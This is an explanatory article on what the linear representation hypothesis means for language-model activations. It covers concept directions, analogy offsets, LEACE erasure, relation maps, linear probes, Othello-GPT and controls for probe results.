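# What "linearly represented" means: rival formulations of the linear representation hypothesis

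## Activations, features and the origin of the hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about how neural networks store information. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers. According to the hypothesis, concepts that people recognise, such as whether the text is in French or whether the person in it is a woman, correspond to directions in the space of those lists. A good deal of research on how language models work internally, or on changing their behaviour without retraining them, relies on this idea, but its meaning is unsettled. In *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch (2023) described setting out to learn whether the hypothesis was true, then quickly giving that up to try to understand what it means.

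### From text to vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of similar layers. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding in a learned table. An embedding is a vector, meaning a list of numbers of fixed length, and the number of entries, d, is its number of dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, has 32 layers and d = 4,096.

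*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens next. Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream. A layer takes in this vector through a linear map (each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers), computes something, and adds the result back to the stream through another linear map. Attention layers, which carry information from one position to another, alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which work on each position separately. In "He is the monarch of England", for example, an attention layer can add information about the monarch to the vector at "England". Because layers only add to the stream, at any depth it is the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added, and a layer can delete something only by adding its negative.

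An activation, written h, is the list of numbers that the network computes for an input at one layer and position. Researchers usually take it from the residual stream. The choice of layer matters because a claim that is true of layer 20 may be false of layer 3.

The individual entries of the residual stream have no special meaning. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model that behaves identically. So people who want to find French in a residual stream look for a direction, and do not expect it to line up with any single entry.

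### Directions, inner products and predictions

We can't picture 4,096 dimensions, but the geometry works just as well in two. On graph paper, we can plot "king" at (1, 1), "queen" at (1, 3), "roi" at (4, 1) and "reine" at (4, 3). The words form a rectangle, with the French words on the right and the female words at the top. Each word is a vector, which we can draw as an arrow from the origin.

We add two vectors by adding their matching entries. Adding (3, 0) to "king" gives "roi", and adding it to "queen" gives "reine", so (3, 0) is the offset from English to French. A vector's direction is the way it points, regardless of its length, so (1, 0), (3, 0) and (6, 0) all have the same direction. All multiples of (3, 0), including negative ones, form a line through the origin. Any such line is a one-dimensional subspace, a plane through the origin is a two-dimensional subspace, and subspaces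 can have more dimensions too.

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The inner product of (1, 0) with "king" or "queen" is 1, and with "roi" or "reine" it is 4, so a threshold of 2.5 separates the two languages. Cosine is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it compares only their directions. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The French offset (3, 0) and the female offset (0, 2) have a cosine of 0.

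A transformer's last step is itself a set of inner products. In the notation of Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, the last layer turns a context x, such as "Long live the", into a vector λ(x), the context embedding. Every token y that the model could produce next has a vector of its own, γ(y), the unembedding vector. The model takes the inner product of λ(x) with each γ(y) and converts the results into probabilities with the softmax formula:

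P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)), where the sum runs over all tokens y′.

The relative probabilities of tokens depend only on the differences between their inner products. If the inner product for "king" is larger than the one for "roi" by 1, "king" is about 2.7 times as probable; if it is larger by 5, "king" is about 148 times as probable. Context embeddings and unembedding vectors both have d entries, but they belong to separate spaces. The token embeddings at the model's input are different from both, despite the similar name.

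### What counts as a feature

A feature, or concept, is a property of the input or output that can be treated as a function from a text to a value, such as "French" or "72% positive". The term is hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first is any function of the input, which would make "cat plus car" a feature just as much as "cat". The second is any property that people understand, which would exclude a chemical structure that nobody has noticed yet, even though a network that predicts how proteins fold may depend on it. The third is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, one of its individual computing units. They wrote with the third definition in mind and admitted that it is slightly circular. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*,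 Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) use a broad definition that includes any concept or relation that researchers try to measure in a network's representations or to manipulate through them.

In the hypothesis, "linear" describes the relation between a feature and the activation, not between the feature and the input. Whether a text is in French, for example, is a complicated function of its letters, and every version of the hypothesis is compatible with this. As Elhage and colleagues note, the same network can therefore look linear or not depending on which features one has in mind.

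English versus French is a very clear example of a feature because it has counterfactual pairs, which are words or texts that differ only in language, such as "king" and "roi".

### From word arithmetic to a named hypothesis

The idea that meanings might be directions is older than the transformer. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) studied the word vectors inside a recurrent network, an older design that processes words one after another. The network was trained on 320 million words of broadcast news. They found that pairs of words in the same relation differed by roughly the same offset. For example, "apple" minus "apples" was close to "car" minus "cars". They used these offsets to solve analogies. To find the word that is to "woman" as "king" is to "man", they computed king − man + woman and searched the vocabulary for the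 word whose vector had the greatest cosine with the result. The result was very close to the vector for "queen".

On 8,000 questions about grammatical forms ("good" is to "better" as "rough" is to what?), their longest vectors, with 1,600 entries, produced the right word 39.6% of the time. The best vectors from an older statistical method managed 16.5%, and guessing would be right a small fraction of a percent of the time. The regularity was therefore real, but it failed on most questions. Accuracy also depended heavily on which questions were used. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

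The hypothesis got its present name and form from Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, who proposed to call a representation linear "if features correspond to directions in activation space." They were partly motivated by the king and queen arithmetic and by neurons in image networks that respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve. Their theoretical reason was that linear maps do most of the arithmetic in a neural network, and that a neuron can pick out a feature that lies along a direction in a single step, whereas a feature represented nonlinearly would take several layers to recover. Their full definition includes a rule for how several features combine, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) conceded that this definition had conflated two different claims.

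The phrase had appeared earlier in unrelated fields. Lee and colleagues found it in a 1976 psychology paper about whether people imagine numbers along a line, and in a 2001 paper on animal learning; a 2007 paper on classifying satellite images used the phrase "non-linear representation hypothesis". Their Google Scholar search, with counts as of December 2025, found 2 new papers containing the phrase in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. These counts measure the phrase's popularity and are little evidence of how well anyone has tested the hypothesis. A substantial fraction of the papers assume the hypothesis to justify using a linear tool.

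### Four senses, one example

Park and colleagues distinguished three meanings of "linear representation". A fourth, that features combine by addition, comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*. Here is each meaning applied to English and French.

- In the subspace sense, going from English to French always moves the representation along one shared direction, or within one small subspace, so that the step from "king" to "roi" runs parallel to the step from "queen" to "reine".
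- In the decodability sense, a linear function of the activation, such as its inner product with one fixed vector, gives the language of the text within a stated error.
- In the additive sense, the activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors, and one of them stands for French and has a weight equal to the intensity of French in the text.
- In the intervention sense, adding one fixed vector to the activation switches the model's output from English to French and leaves other concepts, such as the sex of the monarch, alone.

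In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) also conclude that the hypothesis is a family of claims, but they divide it a little differently, into displacement, decoding, superposition and subspace. They treat a steering vector (a vector added to activations to change behaviour) as a kind of displacement.

In the graph-paper example all four senses hold at once, which makes it easy to treat them as interchangeable. In a real model that can be a mistake, and how much it matters depends on the task. Someone who only wants to monitor a model needs decodability, while someone who wants to steer it needs the intervention sense, including the condition that other concepts stay unchanged.

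The language of a sentence is easy to decode from a model's activations. In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, Kim and Lee (2025) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activation's entries, to distinguish English, French, German, Spanish and Chinese in six models. After the first transformer block, the probes correctly classified between 90.7% and 99.9% of the French sentences, depending on the model, compared with between 0% and 40% before it. One reason for the jump is that the probes received only the vector at each sentence's final token, which cannot contain information about earlier words until the first attention layer has run. Kim and Lee also report an overall accuracy of 99.8%, which is hard to reconcile with their own averages across layers, which range from 85.5% to 96.2% for the six models.

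A probe can find French in an activation even if the model doesn't use that information, so testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, intervened in seven models, with English, Chinese and Spanish. In Qwen 3.5-2B, adding the English-to-Chinese direction at layer 18 produced output in which 99.4% of the characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. So for these languages the direction affects what the model writes. The effect depended on the layer, the steering strength and the target language, and strong steering in late layers often reduced the text to repetition.

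The vector a probe uses to detect a language can work poorly when added to make a model write in that language. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) compares adding this vector with adding the difference between two languages' average activations. Each method gets its best settings and a score out of 100, which combines how often the output is in the right language with how relevant it is to the question. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the difference of averages scores 84.5 on average over all 32 languages, and the probe's vector scores 48.6. The gap is much smaller for French, where the scores are 96.4 and 89.7, than for Greek, where they are 88.4 and 9.0.

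The graph-paper example shows one possible reason a vector can be good for reading and bad for writing, though *CLaS-Bench* does not establish that this is the reason here. If we move every point right by its own height, (x, y) becomes (x + y, y), and the rectangle becomes a slanted parallelogram with "king" at (2, 1), "queen" at (4, 3), "roi" at (5, 1) and "reine" at (7, 3). The offset from English to French is still (3, 0) for both pairs, but the inner product with (1, 0) now mixes language with sex. The vector that reads off language alone is (1, −1), which gives 1 for both English words and 4 for both French ones. But steering along this vector by adding (3, −3) to "king" gives (5, −2) instead of "roi" at (5, 1), because the step also moves the word away from the female ones. Yao and colleagues make the general point that software stores both probe weights and steering vectors as d numbers,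 but a change of coordinates transforms the two differently.

A language model's training objective does not rule out such a slant. Park and colleagues show that applying any invertible linear map to the unembedding vectors, and its inverse transpose to the context embeddings, leaves every probability the model assigns unchanged. The angles between vectors can change, however. The cosine between the French and female offsets was 0 on the original sheet and is 0.71 on the slanted one. A cosine between two concept directions is therefore informative about the concepts only once someone has chosen an inner product and given a reason for the choice.

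## A concept as a shared offset, a subspace or a linear map

The subspace sense covers claims of different strength. The simplest is that a relation is a constant offset, meaning that h(b) − h(a) ≈ v with the same v for every pair (a, b) in the relation, such as ("king", "queen") and ("man", "woman"). A more general claim is that all the information about a concept lies in a subspace of one or more dimensions. One can also describe a relation as a linear map, which may stretch, rotate or flatten the space before shifting it.

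### Constant offsets and analogy tests

The classic evidence for constant offsets comes from analogy tests, such as finding "queen" from king − man + woman. But GloVe scores low on BATS, a larger collection of analogies that Lee and colleagues cite, which counts against the idea that every relation has a constant offset.

A high score can make offsets look more constant than they are. The computed vector only has to be closer to the right word than to the other candidates, and the usual scoring procedure removes the three words in the question from the list. Suppose "reine" sits at (5, 2) on the original graph paper instead of (4, 3). The offset from "roi" to "reine" is now (1, 1), which is shorter than the offset from "king" to "queen", (0, 2), and points 45 degrees away from it. The sum queen − king + roi still gives (4, 3). Its cosine is 0.99 with "king", 0.97 with "reine" and 0.80 with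 an unrelated word, "pain", at (5, 0). The program skips "king" because it is in the question and picks "reine", which is scored as correct.

Related words also tend to lie close together, whether or not they share an offset. If "cars" is the nearest neighbour of "car", even an offset of zero gives the right answer once "car" is excluded as a candidate. A more direct test compares the offsets across many pairs, as Park and colleagues did for counterfactual pairs at the output layer.

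### Subspaces and linear erasure

Offsets are only approximately constant, and the deviations from v could carry information about the concept too. The linear subspace hypothesis rules this out. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) state it as the claim that a linear subspace contains all of the information about a concept, and trace it to a 2016 paper on gender bias in word vectors. They split each activation into a part inside the concept subspace and a part at right angles to it. A concept with m values gets m − 1 dimensions, so singular versus plural needs a line and a concept with six values needs five dimensions. If the hypothesis is true, deleting the subspace should delete the concept and leave everything else unchanged. A constant offset alone doesn't imply this.

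Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear probe beats a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. The proof assumes a convex loss, for which the loss at an average prediction is never higher than the average loss. A linear probe's average output for a class equals its output at the class mean, so the probe can't do better than if every activation sat at its class mean. If the means are equal, the probe would then give the same output for every activation, which is a constant guess. If they differ, giving the probe a small weight along the difference improves on the constant guess under cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers.

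Their erasure method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the mean activation, W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P projects onto the directions that then correlate with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, LEACE removes at most one direction.

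On the slanted sheet of graph paper, "king" is at (2, 1), "queen" at (4, 3), "roi" at (5, 1) and "reine" at (7, 3), so the English mean is (3, 2) and the French mean is (6, 2). LEACE moves both English words 1.5 to the right and both French words 1.5 to the left. "King" and "roi" meet at (3.5, 1), and "queen" and "reine" meet at (5.5, 3). The positions no longer distinguish English from French, but the step from the male to the female word is still (2, 2). Setting every horizontal coordinate to the average, 4.5, would also equalise the means, but it would move the words by an average squared distance of 3.25 instead of 2.25.

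*Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that even when the class means are equal, a linear score may still rank members of one class above members of the other more often than chance. For example, if three French texts score −1, −1 and 2 and three English texts all score 0, both means are 0, but a cutoff of −0.5 classifies five of the six texts correctly. This is consistent with the theorem because accuracy is not a convex loss. A nonlinear probe may recover still more information about the class.

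In practice, LEACE can be very precise. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the vectors that BERT, a Google model from 2018, produced for short biographies. A linear classifier could then only guess the person's gender, while accuracy at predicting profession fell just from 79.3% to 77.3%. They also erased part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the input to every layer of several language models. In Meta's LLaMA-7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. So the model relied heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. In Pythia-12B, an open research model, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 from guessing tokens by their frequency alone. Losing part of speech shouldn't make a model worse than one that ignores the context, so the erasure probably disrupted other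 things.

### How much of a concept fits in its subspace

Guerner and colleagues tested the subspace hypothesis using mutual information (how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another) rather than a probe's accuracy. They computed the mutual information from the model's next-word probabilities.

Comparing the information about a concept before and after deleting its direction would mislead. Suppose a model only ever produces "goes" (70% of the time) and "walk" (30%). Anyone who knows which verb is coming also knows whether it is singular or plural. Deleting the true direction for number would therefore leave all 0.88 bits of information about number in place, and removing them would mean deleting the verb too. To break such correlations, they combined the concept part of an activation from one context with the remaining part from another, and looked at what the model predicted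 from the result.

They used LEACE to find the subspace and defined four measures on these hybrids. Each measure has an ideal value of 1. The table gives their results for English verb number in two models and for French grammatical gender in a smaller model.

| Measure | What a value of 1 means | Number, GPT-2 Large | Number, Llama 2 | Gender, French GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | The rest of the activation has no information about the concept | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
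| Encapsulation | The subspace has all the information about the concept | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Containment | The subspace has no other information about the next word | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Stability | The rest of the activation keeps all other information about the next word | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The ratios compare hybrids with ordinary activations, so they can slightly exceed 1. For verb number, deleting a single line removes about three quarters of the information and does almost no other damage. But the line alone holds only about half of the information, so it is too strong to say it holds all of it. Across all the models and concepts Guerner and colleagues tested, including opinions in restaurant reviews, erasure averaged 0.64 and encapsulation 0.50. They could not tell whether LEACE had found slightly the wrong line or the models encode these concepts partly in a nonlinear way.

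Half may still be enough for control. Replacing the concept part with one from contexts of the desired number made both English models prefer the matching verb form almost as often as they had originally preferred the correct one. The same replacement failed for French gender.

### Relations as affine maps

A constant offset can't be exact for any relation in which different subjects share an object. For example, Jimi Hendrix and Cat Stevens both play the guitar. If adding the same offset v to every musician's vector gave the vector for the right instrument, the vectors for Hendrix and Stevens would both equal h(guitar) − v, so they would be identical. A constant offset also can't represent "next day", because seven equal steps in one direction never lead back to the start.

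An affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant, is more flexible:

h(object) ≈ W h(subject) + b.

Here W is a d × d matrix and b is a vector. If W is the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged, the map adds the same offset b to every vector. Other choices of W can remove the differences between the vectors for two guitarists, or rotate the space.

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such maps for 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The input was the activation at the subject's last token in an early or middle layer, and the output was the final-layer activation from which the model predicts the object, for instance after "Miles Davis plays the". Many nonlinear layers lie between the two, so the researchers approximated them by calculating how much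 each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. They averaged these rates over eight examples to get W, then multiplied W by 2.25 because it underestimated the changes.

They then tested each map on other facts that GPT-J got right. Faithfulness is how often the map's top token matches the model's. For causality, they ran the map backwards to work out what to add to the activation for "Miles Davis" to change "trumpet" into "guitar", and counted how often such edits worked. These are some of their results:

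| Relation | Different objects | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Country to currency | 23 | 58% | 98% |
| Star to constellation | 31 | 41% | 27% |
| Person to mother | 962 | 14% | 39% |
| Company to CEO | 287 | 6% | 31% |

Faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations. A constant offset did worse in every category of relation, so W matters, although the comparison puts the offset at a disadvantage because the subject and object activations come from different layers. None of the linear methods Hernandez and colleagues tried exceeded 6% for company CEOs. They suggest that the sets of names of people and companies may be too large for a model to encode linearly at a single layer.

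How well a linear map captures a relation also seems to depend on how often the relation's subjects and objects appear together in the training data. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted these co-occurrences for GPT-J and two OLMo models. In OLMo-7B, relations whose pairs appeared together about 1,000 times or more on average had a mean causality above 90%. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, this held even early in training, once the pairs had appeared often enough.

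Rare relations usually lacked a good map, even when the model could recall the facts. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but edits through the map worked only 44% of the time. A star and its constellation appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average. The thresholds apply to whole relations, not single facts, and some good maps form below them. Merullo and colleagues didn't vary the training data, so something correlated with frequency may be what produces good maps.

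One possible explanation is how prominent the answer already is in the subject's activation. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same wide spread in faithfulness in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, from 87.5% for capitals to 7.5% for fathers. They used the prompt "… is known for", which mentions no relation, to estimate what the model associates with each subject. Across 28 relations, faithfulness correlated at 0.74 with how highly this estimate ranked the model's eventual answer. They conclude that linearity depends largely on the subject's representation, and less on the relation.

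The number of possible answers also affects how faithful a map is. The map for a name's gender is more faithful than the estimate predicts, probably because there are only two possible answers, while the maps for parents are less faithful than predicted. Scoring only the first token is also a problem, because a map can be marked correct without identifying the full answer. Rohweder and colleagues found that for 54 of 91 people, the model's answer to which university they attended began with "University".

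A map found in one model could also be an accident of how that model arranges its activations. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) considered all the models that assign the same next-token probabilities. They call a question q, such as "What is the written language?", linearly represented if λ(s followed by q) = A λ(s) + a for every text s, at least within the subspace relevant to the answers. They proved that, under certain conditions, either all of these models have this property or none do. Parallel offsets are less robust, since two offsets that are parallel in one model need not be fully parallel in another.

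The equation also connects affine maps to probes. The model scores an answer y by taking an inner product with its unembedding vector γ(y), and

(A λ(s) + a)·γ(y) = λ(s)·Aᵀγ(y) + a·γ(y),

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. So the vector Aᵀγ(y) works as a probe vector: its inner product with the activation for the text alone, plus a constant, gives the score that y would get if the question followed.

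## Reading a concept with a linear probe, and why success is weak evidence

The probe vector Aᵀγ(y) follows from a calculation on the model itself. Researchers usually have no such formula for the concept that interests them, so they learn a probe vector from examples. To find one for French, they run a model on a few thousand English and French sentences and record the activation h that each sentence produces at one layer. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. A linear probe then computes the score

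w·h + b,

where w is the probe vector and b is a single number, and it classifies a sentence as French if the score is positive. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss on the labelled sentences. With more than two classes, the probe has one vector for each class, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities.

Researchers test the probe on sentences held out from training and usually report accuracy or AUROC. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random French sentence higher than a random English one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

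### Separating classes, reading values and using them

A successful probe shows at least that a flat surface divides the two classes. This surface is the hyperplane w·h + b = 0, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. If the probe is perfect, all the French activations lie on one side and all the English ones on the other.

The decodability sense requires more, because the linear function has to give the concept's value. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define this exactly. A probe vector w recovers a feature z on a set of texts S, within an error ε, if

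|w·h(x) − z(x)| < ε for every text x in S.

If a linear function predicts a 0-or-1 feature with an error below 0.5 on every example, a threshold of 0.5 separates the two classes, so a dividing hyperplane exists. But when a feature has degrees, a hyperplane can separate its positive and negative values even if no linear function predicts the degrees accurately. Suppose that film reviews with sentiments of −2, −1, 1 and 2 sit at −1, −3, 3 and 1 on a line. A cut at 0 separates the negative reviews from the positive ones. The linear function that best fits the sentiments, by squared error, halves each position. It therefore scores the mild reviews at ±1.5 and the extreme ones at ±0.5, so the mild reviews get the stronger scores.

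Whether the model uses the value is a separate question. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it, and argue that a claim about either is well defined only for a particular model, layer, feature and distribution of test inputs. Changing only the feature can make a failed probe succeed, as happened with a network trained on a board game.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps between two of the mover's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer with eight layers and 512 dimensions, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only a list of squares, such as A4 and H6, with no board and no rules, yet its top prediction for the next move was legal 99.99% of the time.

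Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, but probes with one hidden layer of neurons had error rates as low as 1.7%. They concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network and changed the labels. They classified each square as "mine", "yours" or empty, relative to the current player, so that black is "mine" on odd turns and "yours" on even ones. On 1,000 held-out games, the accuracies were as follows:

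| Probe and labels | Earliest layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The 62.2% is hardly better than the 61.8% they got by always choosing the most common colour for that square and turn.

A two-dimensional example shows how relabelling can make such a difference. Suppose the horizontal coordinate is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and the vertical coordinate is 1 on odd turns and −1 on even turns. Black discs are then at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs are at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). No straight line separates black from white, because each colour occupies two opposite corners of a square, but a vertical line separates "mine" from "yours". These labels also suit the network's task, because with them a single rule for legal moves applies to both players.

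Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the information the probe reads. In 1,000 positions, they added the probe's vector for "mine" or "yours" at every layer to change one disc's owner in the network's representation of the board. They compared the network's top moves with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The network averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. In this network, then, the probe's vectors work well for changing a disc's represented owner as well as for detecting it, unlike the Greek probe vector in *CLaS-Bench*, which did not work well for intervention.

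The network may also have a way to find legal moves without using the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the legal moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the full board. A simpler rule may be enough to find them when few squares are empty. The intervention still worked in these late positions, with 0.11 errors on average.

A linear probe can also read the board from a network that does not use it to choose moves. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a one-layer version of the network chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes read the board from its activations about as well as from the first layer of larger networks. But its choice of moves did not depend on that information. A four-layer version gave results similar to those of the original network.

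### Every labelling of 1,000 statements

A dividing hyperplane can exist even for labels that mean nothing. Take N vectors in d dimensions, in general position, which means that every set of d or fewer of them is linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). There are 2ᴺ ways to divide them into two labelled classes. According to Cover's function-counting theorem, a hyperplane through the origin can separate exactly

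C(N, d) = 2 Σ binom(N − 1, k), summing from k = 0 to d − 1,

of these labellings. Here binom(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and it is zero when k exceeds n. Thomas Cover published the theorem in 1965, and Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, credit the underlying result to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli.

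The proof, which Orhan (2014) sets out in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, adds one vector at a time. Each separable labelling of the first N vectors extends to at least one separable labelling of all N + 1. It extends to two if a separating hyperplane can pass through the new vector, because a slight tilt then puts that vector on either side. Forcing a hyperplane through a given vector uses up one dimension, so C(N, d − 1) labellings extend in two ways. Therefore

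C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1),

and repeating this step from C(1, d) = 2 gives the formula.

A probe's constant b acts as one extra dimension, in which every activation has the entry 1. For the four corners of a square, this makes three dimensions, so a probe can separate C(4, 3) = 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The other two give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels, which is the black-and-white pattern from Othello.

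Now suppose a researcher labels 1,000 statements as true or false and records their activations in a model with 4,096 dimensions. The sum runs to k = 4,095, but every term after k = 999 is zero, so it equals 2⁹⁹⁹. Doubling gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so all of the roughly 10³⁰¹ possible labellings are separable, including any made by tossing a coin for each statement. A hyperplane that perfectly separates the true statements from the false ones is therefore no evidence that the model represents truth.

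More data weakens this objection quickly. With N = 2d, or 8,192 statements, exactly half of all labellings are separable, and with 10,000 fewer than one in 10⁷⁰ are. Real activations may also not be in general position, for instance because they concentrate in a few directions or a few outlier dimensions dominate. But the theorem counts only perfect separation, and a probe can still fit most of its training examples when N is well above these values.

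### What a held-out test leaves open

If the labels come from coin tosses, a probe that fits 1,000 statements perfectly will still get only about half of new statements right. A held-out test therefore detects a probe that has only memorised individual examples. If a probe passes, the test doesn't show what the probe has found.

A probe may be reading a cue that correlates with the concept. If the true statements in a dataset tend to be shorter than the false ones, a probe can score well by reading length, and it will keep scoring well on held-out statements from the same dataset. *Excess Separability* (2026) addresses an acute case, detecting whether a model was trained on a benchmark's questions. The seen and unseen questions come from different sets, which may differ in style or subject, so the paper requires comparing the probe with the strongest classifier that can be built from the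 surface differences between the sets.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares its probes with a classifier that receives only the frequencies of three- to five-character strings in the input text. Any accuracy this classifier reaches requires no language model. The paper also compares the full activations with random projections of them onto 64 dimensions. These projections keep some of the original information, so they don't provide a chance baseline. But a linear probe in 64 dimensions could separate almost none of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible binary labellings of 1,000 points, so if a probe still works there, its success depends less on having many dimensions.

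Random nonlinear expansion can also make a concept readable even if the model has learned nothing. Consider two neurons that compute x + y and −x − y and replace negative results with zero. For the Othello corners, their outputs add up to 2 for each black disc and 0 for each white one, so a linear probe on these neurons can tell black from white. A wide enough layer of neurons with random weights makes many such functions of the input linearly readable. Testing on held-out inputs won't reveal this, because they pass through the same random layer.

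A narrow test set causes a different problem. If the training and test sentences all follow the template "The city of … is in …", a good score is no evidence that the probe can detect truth in other sentences. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) describe the general case in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. If each type of situation produces activity around its own random point, a linear decoder trained on examples of every type will still classify new examples of those types correctly, even though nothing in the activity connects the types that share a label.

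### Random labels and selectivity

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes classified the evidence supplied to a model into one of three states. Across 13 models, including Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-20b, their accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91. After shuffling, it averaged 0.33, which is chance for three classes.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports a similar collapse for probes that predict whether a model's medical answer is correct. The AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.77 with the real labels and averaged 0.488 with shuffled ones. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including any cue that correlates with correctness, so the collapse doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the probe reads correctness and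 not spurious structure. The shuffled results are more useful as a warning about choosing the best layer after the fact, since in one case the best layer reached 0.622 by chance.

A harder control gives the probe something to memorise. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studies part-of-speech probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. In its control task, each word in the vocabulary is randomly assigned one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and keeps it in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as a past-tense verb. The tags have no linguistic pattern, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. This also works on held-out text, because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

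| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the nonlinear one can memorise nearly any tags, which is a good argument for linear probes. Still, the linear probe gets 71.2% of meaningless tags right, so linear probes can also memorise a lot.

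Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe reaches 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity rises from 26.0 to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's slightly higher accuracy may come from word identities being easier to read there.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy, the accuracy on random tags, measures only the probe. Its own method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. Hewitt and Liang's measure would rank it as the least selective of the probes compared, though other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. Each word always gets the same random tag, and a model's activations contain a lot of information about which word is present, so high control accuracy may partly reflect the representation.

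High selectivity doesn't guarantee that a representation encodes the target property either. If a cue accompanies the property, the cue predicts the real labels but not the random ones, which raises selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property, which is too generous in such cases.

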